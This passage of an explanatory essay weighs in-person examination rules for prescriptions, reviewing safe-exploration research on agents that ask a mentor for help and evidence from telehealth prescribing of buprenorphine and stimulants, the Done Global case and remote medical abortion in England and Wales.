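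For example, suppose a stimulator has settings along a line, responses below 5 are unsafe, and L is 1. A doctor has confirmed that setting 10 gives a response of 8. That is 3 above the threshold, so every setting from 7 to 13 must be safe. SafeOpt tries 13 and measures 7, which shows that settings up to 15 are safe. It then tries 15, measures 5.5, and can go only as far as 15.5. If there is an excellent setting at 30 but some settings in between are unsafe, SafeOpt will never reach it.

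Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses a statistical model to put upper and lower limits on each result. Sui and colleagues proved that every option it tries is safe, with a probability the designer can set as close to 1 as desired. After a finite number of trials, it also finds an option almost as good as the best one it can safely reach. In a test on real film ratings, it started from a user's top rating for *Return of the Jedi* and recommended four films that the user had rated above the threshold. By its fourth recommendation, a standard algorithm with no safety rule had suggested *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations over longer runs, but very rarely.

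The seed set resembles an anchor, since someone must establish that those options are safe before the algorithm starts. But SafeOpt then extends its own scope based on the results it observes, with no further human decision. Utah's AI cannot extend its own scope. An agent that did would have to see what happened after each action, and a refill service may never learn that a patient fell ill.

The same reasoning can set an anchor's lifetime if we treat the months since the examination as another kind of distance. If a patient's safety margin is 6 and can shrink by at most 1 a month, the anchor is good for six months at the same dose, and less if the dose also changes. This works for gradual changes, such as slowly declining kidney function, but not for sudden ones, such as a conflicting prescription from another doctor, which can make a decision unsafe the day after the examination. No interval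 is completely safe against sudden changes, so the renewal formula can only balance costs.

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on L being correct. If responses can actually fall by 3 per unit, the setting at 13 could have given a response of −1, although it counted as safe under the rule. The proof also needs a limit on how complicated the whole response curve can be, expressed as a bound on its "RKHS norm". Fiedler (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, called the need for this bound a central obstacle to using such algorithms in the real world, and proposed a version that needs only L. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), wrong values for the norm bound led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments.

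Later work has reduced this problem without removing it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents an algorithm that estimates the norm from data and has its own safety proof, but it describes estimating L as similarly difficult. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) criticises most algorithms of this type for using a fixed value instead of the confidence setting that the proofs require. A review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), still describes finding an upper limit for L as "not trivial". For a medical anchor, someone must therefore know how quickly a safe decision can become unsafe, and the examination doesn't provide that information.

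### When an agent can stop asking

SafeOpt learns from the results of its own actions, so it is unsuitable if one bad result can't be undone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that learns only by asking a mentor, meaning a human or other trusted adviser. In each case, the agent either acts alone or asks what the mentor would do and does that. Each question is a form of per-action approval, but the agent remembers the answer and can use it as an anchor for similar cases.

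The agent's goal is to get through all its cases without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Its overall chance of success is the product of its chances in each case, so an agent with a 0.1 percent risk per case has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 cases. Plaut and colleagues wanted the gap between the agent's overall chance and the mentor's to shrink to zero as the number of cases grows, while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of them.

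Their main assumption is "local generalization": if the agent faces case x and copies what the mentor did in case x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L times the distance between the cases from what it would be if the agent took the mentor's action for x.

Even with this assumption, their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of cases grows if the share that the agent asks about shrinks to zero. This is true even if the mentor would always have avoided catastrophe. They prove it by dividing the range of cases into many narrow slices, each with its own correct action, so that an answer about one slice gives no information about the next.

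With a million cases, 10,000 slices and L = 1 across the whole range, a wrong choice carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions must still guess in at least nine-tenths of the slices. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all the cases is about 1 in 77,000.

The second theorem is more encouraging, because it shows that the agent can ask less and less often and become almost as safe as the mentor if the mentor's decisions follow a rule from a known family that isn't too complex. The measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "approve if blood pressure is below some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off can refuse the lower of two readings and approve the higher.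 The theorem also requires either some randomness in which cases arrive or a stricter limit on the family of rules.

The algorithm tracks which rules fit the mentor's answers and uses them to propose an action. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the case is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. For example, suppose a mentor has approved refills at systolic readings of 140 and 150 and refused one at 180, and the agent counts readings within 10 as close. At 145, the agent approves the refill without asking. At 165, it might propose approval, but the nearest approved reading is 15 away, so it asks. If the mentor refuses, the cut-off must be between 150 and 165.

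It might still wrongly approve a refill at 156. But local generalization limits how dangerous a mistake so close to an approved case can be, and learning the mentor's rule keeps the number of mistakes small. The proof needs both, because in the slice example closeness made each mistake nearly harmless, but there were far too many of them.

The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), covers agents whose actions permanently affect the situations they face later, and which must do useful work as well as avoid disaster. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem shows the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent doesn't know in advance which is which. It can't solve this by trial and error, because a wrong choice is permanent, but it can by asking one question.

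Under some earlier definitions of success, an agent in Hell would have been doing well, because no action available there was better. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place. Under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, they proved that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both shrink to zero.

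Both can shrink very slowly. If n features describe each case, the upper limit on the number of questions grows like the number of cases to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For a million cases, ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten. An agent might need far fewer in practice, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of past decisions could improve the limits a lot. But a patient's medical record has many more than ten features, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a medical AI could soon stop asking.

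### When similar cases differ in what matters

Local generalization fails if the agent's data leave out something important. Suppose a specialist has told the man on lisinopril to stop taking it. If that advice isn't in the data, he looks the same as a man who should keep taking the drug, so the distance between the two cases is zero. The assumption then implies that copying the mentor's decision from one man to the other adds no risk, which is false for every value of L.

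Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with X-rays. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres probably carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, treating size as a single number would be misleading. They answer that a better description of the cases would show them as different. The agent doesn't need that description, but it must measure distances as if it had it. They acknowledge that this is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has built. That is a reason to put more medical information into an anchor, although doing so increases the excluded share, q.

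*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that decides when to stop without measuring distance. The agent learns from an expert's recorded decisions, then works in a new setting where it has seen which situations the expert encountered but not what the expert did. It finds several rules that fit all the recorded decisions, follows one, and stops as soon as another disagrees. For instance, if every patient whose refill a doctor approved had both a low dose and a normal blood test, the doctor might have based the decision on either. The agent would stop at a patient with a low dose and an abnormal test, because a rule based on the dose and a rule based on the test would disagree.

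Goel and colleagues proved that such an agent rarely stops in the original setting and, in the new one, does almost as well as the expert until it stops. If none of the candidate rules fits the expert exactly, the guarantee weakens gradually. But their measure of loss counts only what happens before the agent stops, so it leaves out the harm to a patient left without a refill. Someone using this method would have to add the harm from exclusion separately.

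### When there is no mentor, or the mentor is wrong

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removed the mentor and let the agent decline to act. Declining always scores zero, while acting can bring a limited benefit or an unlimited loss. They proved that an agent that always acts on its first case, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every case is far from anything familiar, the agent can't safely find out whether acting would help, so it should always decline, even though it may give up a benefit each time.

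For less extreme situations, Liaw and Plaut designed an agent that acts only within a trusted region around familiar cases and stops acting in any part of it where results are bad. The limit on its losses includes a term for cases outside the region, where it always declines. This term plays the same role as q(B − pH) in the cost model. It shrinks over a longer run because they let the trusted region grow with the planned number of cases. An in-person rule with a fixed scope, by contrast, keeps excluding the same people.

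A mentor who makes mistakes is a separate problem, because the guarantee in the first Plaut paper is relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the agent is guaranteed only a chance close to 90 percent. The guarantee also holds only if the mentor follows a fixed policy, which a tired doctor may not do. Plaut and colleagues accept that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and write that without one, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether."

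An agent can sometimes do better than an adviser who is safe but mediocre at the task. In work announced by MIRI's *New paper* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy studied an agent that avoids traps by occasionally handing a decision to an adviser. According to the sequel by Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance if the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one.

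*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) relies on the same condition. Its agent gets good rewards but assigns some probability to an enormous loss from anything truly new. When its expected reward falls below a set level, a mentor takes over. If the assumed loss is large enough and a short computer program could recognise a given kind of disaster, the agent never causes that kind of disaster before a mentor does. The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and it avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. The protection also weakens each time the disaster occurs, so if mentors make the same mistake often enough, the agent may start making it too.

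## What happened when the in-person rule was lifted for opioid treatment and stimulants

The March 2020 suspension of the in-person rule covered both buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, and stimulants such as Adderall, which treat attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Patients who can't get buprenorphine because of the rule may die of an overdose. Psychiatric News' *One in 10 Patients Starts Buprenorphine Treatment for OUD via Telehealth* (2025) quotes Beth McGinty, a health policy researcher at Weill Cornell Medicine, who says the drug halves the risk of opioid overdose. Stimulants raise the opposite concern, that prescribing without an in-person visit is too easy to abuse. Anyone can look up the symptoms of ADHD before an appointment, and the pills are easy to sell, so if lifting the rule does serious harm, stimulants are a likely place to find it.

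### Few treatments began without a visit

Clinicians made only modest use of telehealth to start buprenorphine after the in-person rule was lifted. *Examining the use of telehealth to initiate buprenorphine* covers 377,528 buprenorphine treatments that began between 2018 and 2022. On average, providers started 0.7 percent of their patients remotely in 2019, 8.4 percent in 2020 and 8.0 percent in 2022.

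The Ryan Haight Act's in-person rule would have allowed most of the remote buprenorphine starts that took place after it was lifted. *Tele-Buprenorphine Initiations for Opioid Use Disorder Without In-Person Relationships* (McGinty, Ge and colleagues, 2025) examined insurance claims for 228,598 treatments that began between March 2020 and November 2022. Clinicians started 22,601 of them remotely, but in 72 percent of those cases the patient had seen the same clinician in person within the previous two years. The remaining 6,313 remote starts made up less than 3 percent of all starts. Some of those patients had probably seen the clinician more than two years earlier, which the Act would also have accepted.

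Studies of remote and in-person starts therefore mostly compare patients who have all met their clinician. McGinty and colleagues knew of no study that compared the results of remote starts with and without such a meeting. The research on buprenorphine can show whether a video appointment works as well as a clinic appointment, but it provides much less evidence about whether the earlier visit mattered.

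The number of people starting treatment didn't rise either. In *Associations Between State Policies Facilitating Telehealth and Buprenorphine Episode Initiation and Duration*, Stein, Saloner and colleagues (2024) used data covering about 92 percent of prescriptions from US retail pharmacies. They counted 580,931 new treatments from mid-March to December 2019 and 551,752 in the same months of 2020. The estimated average change, a 2.1 percent fall, was not statistically significant. They also studied four state policies meant to encourage telehealth, such as making insurers pay as much for a remote visit as for one in a clinic. None was associated with an increase in new treatments, and states that introduced the equal-pay rule in 2020 had about 7 percent fewer than the year before.

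Patients who had just started treatment stayed in it longer. Treatments that began in the first 13 days of March 2020 lasted about 150 days on average, compared with 139 a year earlier. Stein and colleagues suggest that these longer stays may have left less room for new patients. Federal law at the time limited each prescriber to 30, 100 or 275 buprenorphine patients, and suspending the in-person rule did not change that limit.

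This null result is hard to interpret because the suspension applied to the whole country at once, so no state remained under the old rule for comparison. Clinics were also closing in the same weeks, and new treatments might have fallen much further if patients had still needed an in-person visit.

### Retention and overdose

The largest outcome study, *Receipt of Telehealth Services, Receipt and Retention of Medications* (Jones, Shoff and colleagues, 2022), used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. It compared 70,538 people who began care for opioid addiction between March and August 2020, and were followed until February 2021, with 105,240 people who had begun care a year earlier. The share who used telehealth for their addiction rose from 0.6 percent in the earlier group to 19.6 percent in the later one, but the share who needed treatment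 for an overdose barely changed, from 18.5 to 18.4 percent.

Within the pandemic group, telehealth users had 33 percent lower odds of a treated overdose than non-users, after adjustment for age, other illnesses and other recorded differences. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Among the 8,854 people who got medication for their addiction, telehealth users also had 27 percent higher odds of having it on at least four days in five, a measure of staying in treatment.

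Jones, Shoff and colleagues (2023) later linked these patients to death records in *Association of Receipt of Opioid Use Disorder–Related Telehealth Services and Medications*. They found that telehealth users also had 33 percent lower odds of dying from an overdose. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 8 to 52 percent lower. But overdose deaths in the whole group were more common than a year earlier, at 5.1 per 1,000 people, up from 3.7.

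Those two findings are compatible. Four in five people in the pandemic group never used telehealth for their addiction. Even if telehealth caused the entire difference in treated overdoses, it would have lowered the group's overall rate by only about one percentage point. The pandemic could easily have hidden a change of that size, since overdose deaths rose about 31 percent nationally between 2019 and 2020.

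But telehealth may not have caused the difference. Only about one in eight people in the pandemic group received any medication for addiction, so the comparison is between people who were in touch with a clinician and many who were getting little treatment. The 2023 paper adjusts for medication and how often people received care, but it can't adjust for motivation. Timing is another problem, because both papers count a telehealth visit at any point in the study. Someone who died in the second week had little time to have one, and this alone would make telehealth look protective.

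The Medicare figures don't show that the suspension brought more people to buprenorphine. The share who got it from a pharmacy fell slightly, from 9.2 to 8.5 percent. More people received medication overall because more got methadone, an older treatment, from specialised clinics that Medicare began covering only in January 2020.

Hammerslag, Mack and colleagues (2023), in *Telemedicine Buprenorphine Initiation and Retention in Opioid Use Disorder Treatment*, reduced the timing problem by grouping patients by how they started treatment. They used 2020 records from Kentucky and Ohio for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They counted a start as remote if the patient had a telehealth appointment for opioid addiction in the week before collecting their first buprenorphine prescription. Remote starts rose from about 2 percent of all starts in early 2020 to about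 16 percent that spring.

Ninety days later, 45 percent of the Kentucky patients and 28.5 percent of the Ohio patients were still taking buprenorphine without a gap of more than a week. Patients who started remotely had 13 percent higher odds of staying on it in Kentucky and 19 percent higher in Ohio, a difference of roughly three or four percentage points. Hammerslag and colleagues found no clear difference in nonfatal overdoses, but overdoses were rare, and the Kentucky result is compatible with anything from 44 percent lower odds to 40 percent higher.

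In both states, patients who had recently overdosed were less likely to start treatment remotely. Clinicians may have chosen to see riskier patients in person, or those patients may have started in person for other reasons. Hammerslag and colleagues adjusted for recorded overdoses but could not adjust for a clinician's impression that a patient was unstable. They also required patients to stay enrolled in Medicaid throughout, which excluded anyone who died or went to jail.

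Other studies mostly agree on retention. In *Use of and Retention on Video, Telephone, and In-Person Buprenorphine Treatment*, Frost, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that military veterans with any remote visit were more likely to stay in treatment for 90 days than those with only in-person visits. Here too, this may partly be because patients who stay longer have more chances to have a remote visit. Among new patients who used telehealth, those with at least one video visit had 47 percent higher odds of staying than those who only used the telephone. This somewhat supports the DEA's caution about telephone prescribing, although people without a good internet connection may have other difficulties that make it harder to stay in treatment.

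I.M. Matters' *Telehealth visits may improve outcomes for opioid use disorder* (2023) describes a study of insured adults in which those who started treatment remotely had a 36 percent lower overdose rate than those who started in person. Olsen's news report, *Study*, describes a comparison of about 11,800 patients, some whose clinicians used telehealth a lot and some whose clinicians used it little. The two groups did not differ in the number of visits, in how many patients began medication, or in adverse outcomes. Because this study grouped patients by their clinicians' habits, patients' own preferences and motivation are less likely to have affected its results, and it does not show the apparent benefit of telehealth seen in the first study.

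| Study | Patients | Comparison | Retention | Overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, 2022 | Medicare, 70,538 in the pandemic group | Any telehealth for addiction, or none | 27% higher odds | Treated overdose: 33% lower odds |
| Jones and colleagues, 2023 | Medicare, 70,479 in the pandemic group | Any telehealth for addiction, or none | – | Fatal overdose: 33% lower odds |
| Hammerslag and colleagues | Medicaid, Kentucky and Ohio | Remote start or in-person start | 13% and 19% higher odds | No clear difference |
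| Frost and colleagues | 4,338 veterans starting treatment | Any remote visit, or only in-person visits | 31% higher odds | – |
| Study in I.M. Matters | Insured adults | Remote start or in-person start | More likely to refill | 36% lower rate |
| Study in Olsen | About 11,800 insured patients | Clinicians with high or low telehealth use | No difference in visits | No difference in adverse outcomes |

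A few results favor starting in person. *Innovations at the intersection of homelessness and substance use*, a review, cites a study in Washington, DC, in which 68 percent of patients who started remotely were still in treatment after 90 days, compared with 94 percent of those who started in person. The review adds that the two groups may have differed from the beginning.

Some of the most favourable figures come from smartphone app programmes. *Characterizing app-based telemedicine for opioid use disorder treatment* cites an estimate that patients in one such programme had a 61 percent lower risk of stopping buprenorphine within six months than patients treated in person. People who sign up for an app may be unusually organised or have steadier lives, which could explain some of the difference.

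Studies from 2026 still don't settle how telehealth compares with in-person treatment. Smith, Witcraft and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine and increased retention in medications for opioid use disorder treatment*, compared 204 telemedicine patients at an academic medical centre with 247 patients seen in person before the pandemic, so the groups differ in when they were treated as well as how they were seen. Monico, Bambury and colleagues (2026), in *Retention in Telehealth-Delivered Buprenorphine Treatment for Opioid Use Disorder*, followed patients for 24 months, much longer than most studies. But they set out to describe a single telehealth-only programme, and several of them work for Boulder Care, which provides such treatment.

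These studies are good evidence that remote patients stay in treatment about as long as others, but weak evidence that telehealth itself prevents overdoses. The case against a compulsory visit depends only on the first point, because losing treatment is so dangerous. In the Medicare group, about 5 people in 1,000 died of an overdose over roughly nine months. If buprenorphine halves that risk, a rule that keeps 1,000 such people out of treatment would lead to two or three more deaths in the same period. This estimate is rough because some of those people would find a clinic and Medicare patients are not typical. Still, the visit would have to prevent a similar amount of harm to be worthwhile.

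### Whether more buprenorphine reached the wrong people

The DEA feared diversion most. Tanz, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Characteristics of Buprenorphine-Involved Overdose Deaths*, looked for signs of it in death records from 31 states and the District of Columbia. They compared the nine months before the suspension with the 15 months after it. Of the 74,474 people who died of an opioid overdose over the two periods, 1,955 (2.6 percent) had buprenorphine listed as a cause. The monthly share fluctuated but didn't increase. It was 3.6 percent in the first month and 2.1 percent in the last.

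Deaths from illicit fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, were rising fast, so a stable share could hide an increase in buprenorphine deaths. The typical monthly number of deaths involving buprenorphine rose from 67 to 85. But nearly all of the increase was in deaths that also involved fentanyl, and 93 percent of all buprenorphine deaths involved at least one other drug. If remote prescribing had released a dangerous amount of buprenorphine, one would expect more buprenorphine deaths without fentanyl.

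Tanz and colleagues also looked in investigators' records for evidence that the people who died were in treatment with medication for opioid addiction. They found it for only 20 percent of those with buprenorphine listed as a cause of death. The others may have bought the drug, kept tablets from an earlier prescription, or been in treatment that the investigators missed, and death records don't show which. These records also leave out people who use diverted buprenorphine and survive, including those who take it to avoid withdrawal because they can't get a prescription.

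### Stimulant prescriptions rose, mostly among adults

Unlike new buprenorphine treatments, stimulant prescriptions increased. *Trends in Stimulant Prescription Fills Among Commercially Insured Children and Adults* (Danielson, Bohm and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used insurance claims from people aged 5 to 64 with insurance through an employer. The share who collected at least one stimulant prescription in a year rose from 3.6 percent in 2016 to 3.8 percent in 2020 and 4.1 percent in 2021.

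Most of the last increase came from women and from men over 25. In one year, the share rose from 5.2 to 6.2 percent among women aged 20 to 24 and fell from 10.2 to 9.9 percent among boys aged 10 to 14. Adult use was already growing before the pandemic. Among women aged 35 to 39, it rose by an average of 6.6 percent a year from 2016 to 2020, and then by 17.5 percent in 2021.

Claims data don't show which of these prescriptions came from telehealth, and Danielson and colleagues say they can't attribute the rise to telehealth. The pandemic may also have worsened people's symptoms or led them to seek help for long-standing problems. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults* reports on a CDC survey of 444 adults with ADHD in late 2023. In that survey, 30.5 percent had used telehealth to get a prescription since March 2020, but only 8.9 percent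 had received their diagnosis entirely by telehealth.

A rise in stimulant prescriptions also does not show over-prescribing, since doctors may have missed many adults with ADHD in the past. Danielson and colleagues point out that the United States had no clinical guideline for diagnosing and treating ADHD in adults, although it had well-established ones for children. Without one for adults, it is hard to say how many of the extra prescriptions were mistakes, or what a doctor should have checked at an in-person visit.

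### Addiction after a remote start

Gavin's *Does getting ADHD drugs via telehealth increase addiction risk?* describes a study in which Joanne Constantin and colleagues at the University of Michigan followed 77,153 people who started a stimulant in 2021 and had no addiction diagnosis in the previous year. More than 21,000 of them started through telehealth. Over the next year, 3.7 percent of the telehealth group were diagnosed with addiction, compared with 3.2 percent of those who started in person.

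The telehealth patients were also much more likely to have depression, anxiety or another psychiatric condition, all of which raise the risk of addiction. Once Constantin and colleagues adjusted for this, the difference disappeared for the whole group but remained for people aged 26 to 34. They suggest this is because adults of this age get their medicines without a parent's supervision. The result could also be due to chance, since testing more age groups makes a chance finding more likely.

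Psychiatric News' *Stimulant Prescription Via Telehealth Does Not Increase Substance Misuse Risk, Studies Find* (2025) describes a similar pattern in survey data. Nina Gao and Mark Olfson of Columbia University studied 63,795 adults who had seen a health professional in the past year. Those who had used telehealth had 25 to 46 percent higher odds of misusing prescription opioids, sedatives or stimulants, but the differences were no longer significant once Gao and Olfson adjusted for earlier misuse of the same drug. The survey covered all kinds of telehealth, so many of these people probably used it for reasons unrelated to these drugs.

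Vinod Rao and colleagues, whose work the same article describes, came closer to testing the effect of the visit itself. They used a large north-eastern US health system's records of 7,944 patients aged 12 and over who were first prescribed a stimulant between March 2020 and August 2023. Patients who started by telehealth were no more likely to develop a substance use disorder overall, but they had about six times the odds of developing an addiction to stimulants.

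The sixfold figure is based on very few cases. According to MGH Psychiatry News' *Telehealth Prescribing of ADHD Medications*, 17 of the patients who started by telehealth developed a stimulant addiction, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.3 to 28. If the figure is right, it means perhaps three or four extra cases per 1,000 patients. Rao and colleagues thought the result might be spurious, or that patients who chose telehealth might already have been at higher risk, for example because they lacked reliable transport.

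They also compared patients whose prescriber had seen them in person with patients whose prescriber never had. If the lack of a physical meeting caused the stimulant addictions, the second group should have done worse. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, patients with a purely remote prescriber had 15 percent lower odds of a substance use disorder and 28 percent higher odds of a stimulant addiction, but neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence interval for stimulant addiction runs from about a third of the odds to nearly five times the odds, so the comparison can't rule out a serious effect. It is still some of the most direct evidence on whether the meeting matters, and it gives little support to the rule.

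Even this comparison doesn't perfectly test the effect of a prior in-person visit, because the prescriber might have first seen the patient in person after writing the prescription. The patients also came from an established health system. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Rao and colleagues work, stressed comprehensive diagnosis and routine follow-up even though it presented remote relationships as generally safe. A company that skipped both could have had very different results.

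All of these studies measure harm only to the patient who received the prescription. A student who sells half of his Adderall to classmates may never become addicted, and any harm to the classmates won't appear in his records. If easier access puts more people on stimulants, the number who become addicted can also rise even if the risk per patient stays the same, although more people with ADHD will get treatment that helps them.

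Later data are also difficult to interpret because patients could choose how they received care. Rolison and Bloch (2023), in *Revisiting best practices*, observed that patients by then chose remote mental health care mainly because it was accessible, convenient and comfortable, and less out of fear of infection. Studying later years therefore avoids some of the disruption of 2020, but the differences between people who choose video and people who choose a clinic matter more.

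### Done Global and Cerebral

Averages from ordinary clinics are little help in judging a company that sets out to sell prescriptions. Done Global, a Californian telehealth company, charged a monthly subscription and advertised easy access to Adderall. FindLaw explains that the relaxed federal rules allowed it to provide this access without any in-person meeting. In November 2025, a jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its former clinical president, David Brody, of illegally distributing controlled drugs and conspiring to commit health care fraud. The jury also convicted the founder of conspiring to obstruct justice. In July 2026, a judge sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined them $1 million each.

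Done's scheme distributed more than 37 million Adderall pills, according to the IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026). Done limited first appointments to half the usual length and pressed clinicians to diagnose ADHD even when they did not believe the patient had it. It fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not go along. Some who complied earned up to $60,000 a month for signing prescriptions at a rate of one every 30 seconds.

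Done handled refills even worse than first diagnoses. Its software generated a message saying that the patient wanted more, and a prescriber signed the refill. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Refills continued while patients were in involuntary psychiatric care and after patients had died. Three mothers testified that they had tried desperately to stop Done from prescribing to their children, and that the company ignored them. Brody prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people without evaluating any of them or opening any of their records.

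Done nominally had two human checks: a clinician's earlier decision about the patient, which the refills relied on, and a prescriber's approval of each refill. But the clinician's decision was hurried and never expired, and the prescriber approved refills without looking at the case. Software that renews prescriptions based on an old diagnosis could fail in the same way.

Requiring one prior in-person visit would certainly have hindered this. Done would have needed premises and clinicians near its patients, which would have made it much harder to build a national business quickly. Brody couldn't have prescribed to thousands of strangers unless he was covering for colleagues who had examined them. The trip alone might have deterred people who responded to an advertisement on impulse.

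But a short meeting in a rented office would have satisfied the Act, and Done could then have refilled a patient's prescriptions for years. The psychiatric crises and deaths came after treatment began, so only a later check could have caught them. Limiting how long a diagnosis could justify refills would have helped these patients more than a single visit at the start.

Suspending the in-person rule didn't make Done's conduct legal, because prescriptions still needed a legitimate medical purpose. Prosecutors could look at the whole business. Arnall Golden Gregory's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, a law firm's analysis, warns that the government may treat subscription models, automated refills, clinicians' pay and limits on visits as evidence that executives knew about improper prescribing. Such enforcement can reach a company that follows every formal step, but it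 is slow. National pharmacy chains had begun to block Done's prescriptions years before the verdict, and the founder created a second company to get around the blocks.

Cerebral, another telehealth company that prescribed stimulants, agreed in November 2024 to pay more than $3.65 million to settle its case. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn said its business practices encouraged the unauthorised distribution of controlled drugs. As with Done, prosecutors objected to how the company influenced its prescribers.

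### Clinics that saw every patient

Florida's pain clinics show that a business can over-prescribe just as freely when it sees patients in person. Around 2010, many of these clinics sold large amounts of oxycodone, a strong opioid, to people who paid in cash and often came from other states. A doctor saw them, usually briefly, and the clinic often supplied the pills on the spot. The CDC reported in 2014 that 98 of the 100 US doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices in 2010 were in Florida.

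The Ryan Haight Act was already in force, but it applied to prescriptions over the internet, and these clinics would have met its in-person requirement anyway. Florida responded by making pain clinics register with the state, stopping most doctors from dispensing the strongest opioids from their own offices, and taking part in raids on the worst clinics. The death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by about half between 2010 and 2012. Florida's measures may not explain the whole drop, because the maker of OxyContin, a leading brand of oxycodone, replaced it in 2010 with a version that is harder to crush and inject.

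At a clinic that earns money from every prescription, the detection rate in the cost model can be close to zero, because the doctor who is supposed to refuse unsuitable patients loses income by refusing them. Done's prescribers had the same incentive, and requiring in-person appointments would not have removed it.

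## What happened when abortion pills no longer required a visit

The law on controlled drugs never specified what a visit had to include, so the evidence on opioids and stimulants shows little about what an examination can find. Abortion pills are a better test. Until 2020, every patient in Britain who wanted them had an ultrasound scan in a clinic. Within weeks of the first lockdown, most patients no longer had one.

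A medical abortion uses two drugs. Mifepristone blocks a hormone that the pregnancy needs, and misoprostol, taken a day or two later, makes the womb expel the pregnancy. A clinician first has to know how long the patient has been pregnant, because the usual limit for taking the pills at home is 10 weeks. The clinician also has to know whether the pregnancy is ectopic (growing outside the womb, usually in a fallopian tube), because the pills don't end an ectopic pregnancy, which can rupture and cause dangerous bleeding. Finally, the clinician has to know whether someone is forcing the patient to have the abortion. A scan helps establish the length and location of the pregnancy, while coercion is more likely to come out in a private conversation.

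Opponents of abortion count easier access as a harm and supporters count it as a benefit, so they would give B opposite signs in the cost model. Both sides can use the same evidence on the narrower medical question of whether more patients were harmed once the visit was no longer required.

### England and Wales before and after April 2020

By 30 March 2020, emergency orders allowed patients throughout Britain to take both drugs at home after a telephone or video consultation. *Effectiveness, safety and acceptability of no‐test medical abortion* (Aiken, Lohr and colleagues, 2021) compared patients treated in January and February with those treated between April and June. The data came from the three largest providers and covered 85 percent of medical abortions in England and Wales.

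| Outcome | Before: everyone scanned (22,158 abortions) | After: scan only if needed (29,984 abortions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for treatment | 10.7 days | 6.5 days |
| Treated at six weeks or earlier | 25% | 40% |
| Complete without surgery | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Bleeding that needed a transfusion | 8 patients | 7 patients |
| Death, major surgery, or infection needing hospital admission | 0 | 0 |
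| Ectopic pregnancy found before treatment | 37 | 39 |
| Ectopic pregnancy found after treatment | 2 | 10 |
| Pregnancy later found to exceed 10 weeks | 0 | 11 |

Waiting times fell by four days while they grew in most of the health service, although the pandemic may also have led patients to seek help earlier. All 11 patients who turned out to be more than 10 weeks pregnant completed the abortion at home without further complications.

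The figures for ectopic pregnancy are less reassuring. The overall rate was the same in both periods, but clinicians found 95 percent of the cases before treatment in the first period and 80 percent in the second. The number found later rose from 2 to 10. That rise was not statistically significant, but with only 12 such cases in all, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

If the increase is real, there were between two and three extra late discoveries per 10,000 patients. About 6,100 of those patients avoided a visit, so that is roughly one late discovery for every 2,500 visits avoided. Aiken and colleagues argue that an ectopic pregnancy needs to be found before it does harm, not necessarily before the patient takes the pills, which have no effect on it. They add that earlier treatment may speed up the discovery, because very light bleeding after misoprostol is a warning sign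 that the patient would not otherwise have had.

Several of these researchers had a stake in the result. Lohr, for instance, was medical director of one of the three providers.

### Who still needed a scan

A clinician decided who still needed a scan by asking each patient for the date of her last period and about her risk of an ectopic pregnancy. If the date put her under 10 weeks and her risk was low, she could get the pills by post or collect them. Otherwise she had to come in. The reasons for a scan included an uncertain date, pain on one side with bleeding, and a contraceptive coil still in place. SOGC, Canada's society of obstetricians and gynaecologists, also lists a previous ectopic pregnancy, surgery on the fallopian tubes, past pelvic infection and assisted conception.

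In the second period, 61 percent of patients had the fully remote service and clinicians saw the rest in person. The remote patients had a slightly higher success rate, 99.2 percent compared with 98.1 percent. Aiken and colleagues suggest that patients at home could better control when they took the pills. But the questions were designed to send the harder cases to the clinic, so one would expect the clinic's results to look worse. The comparison between the two periods is more informative because it includes all patients.

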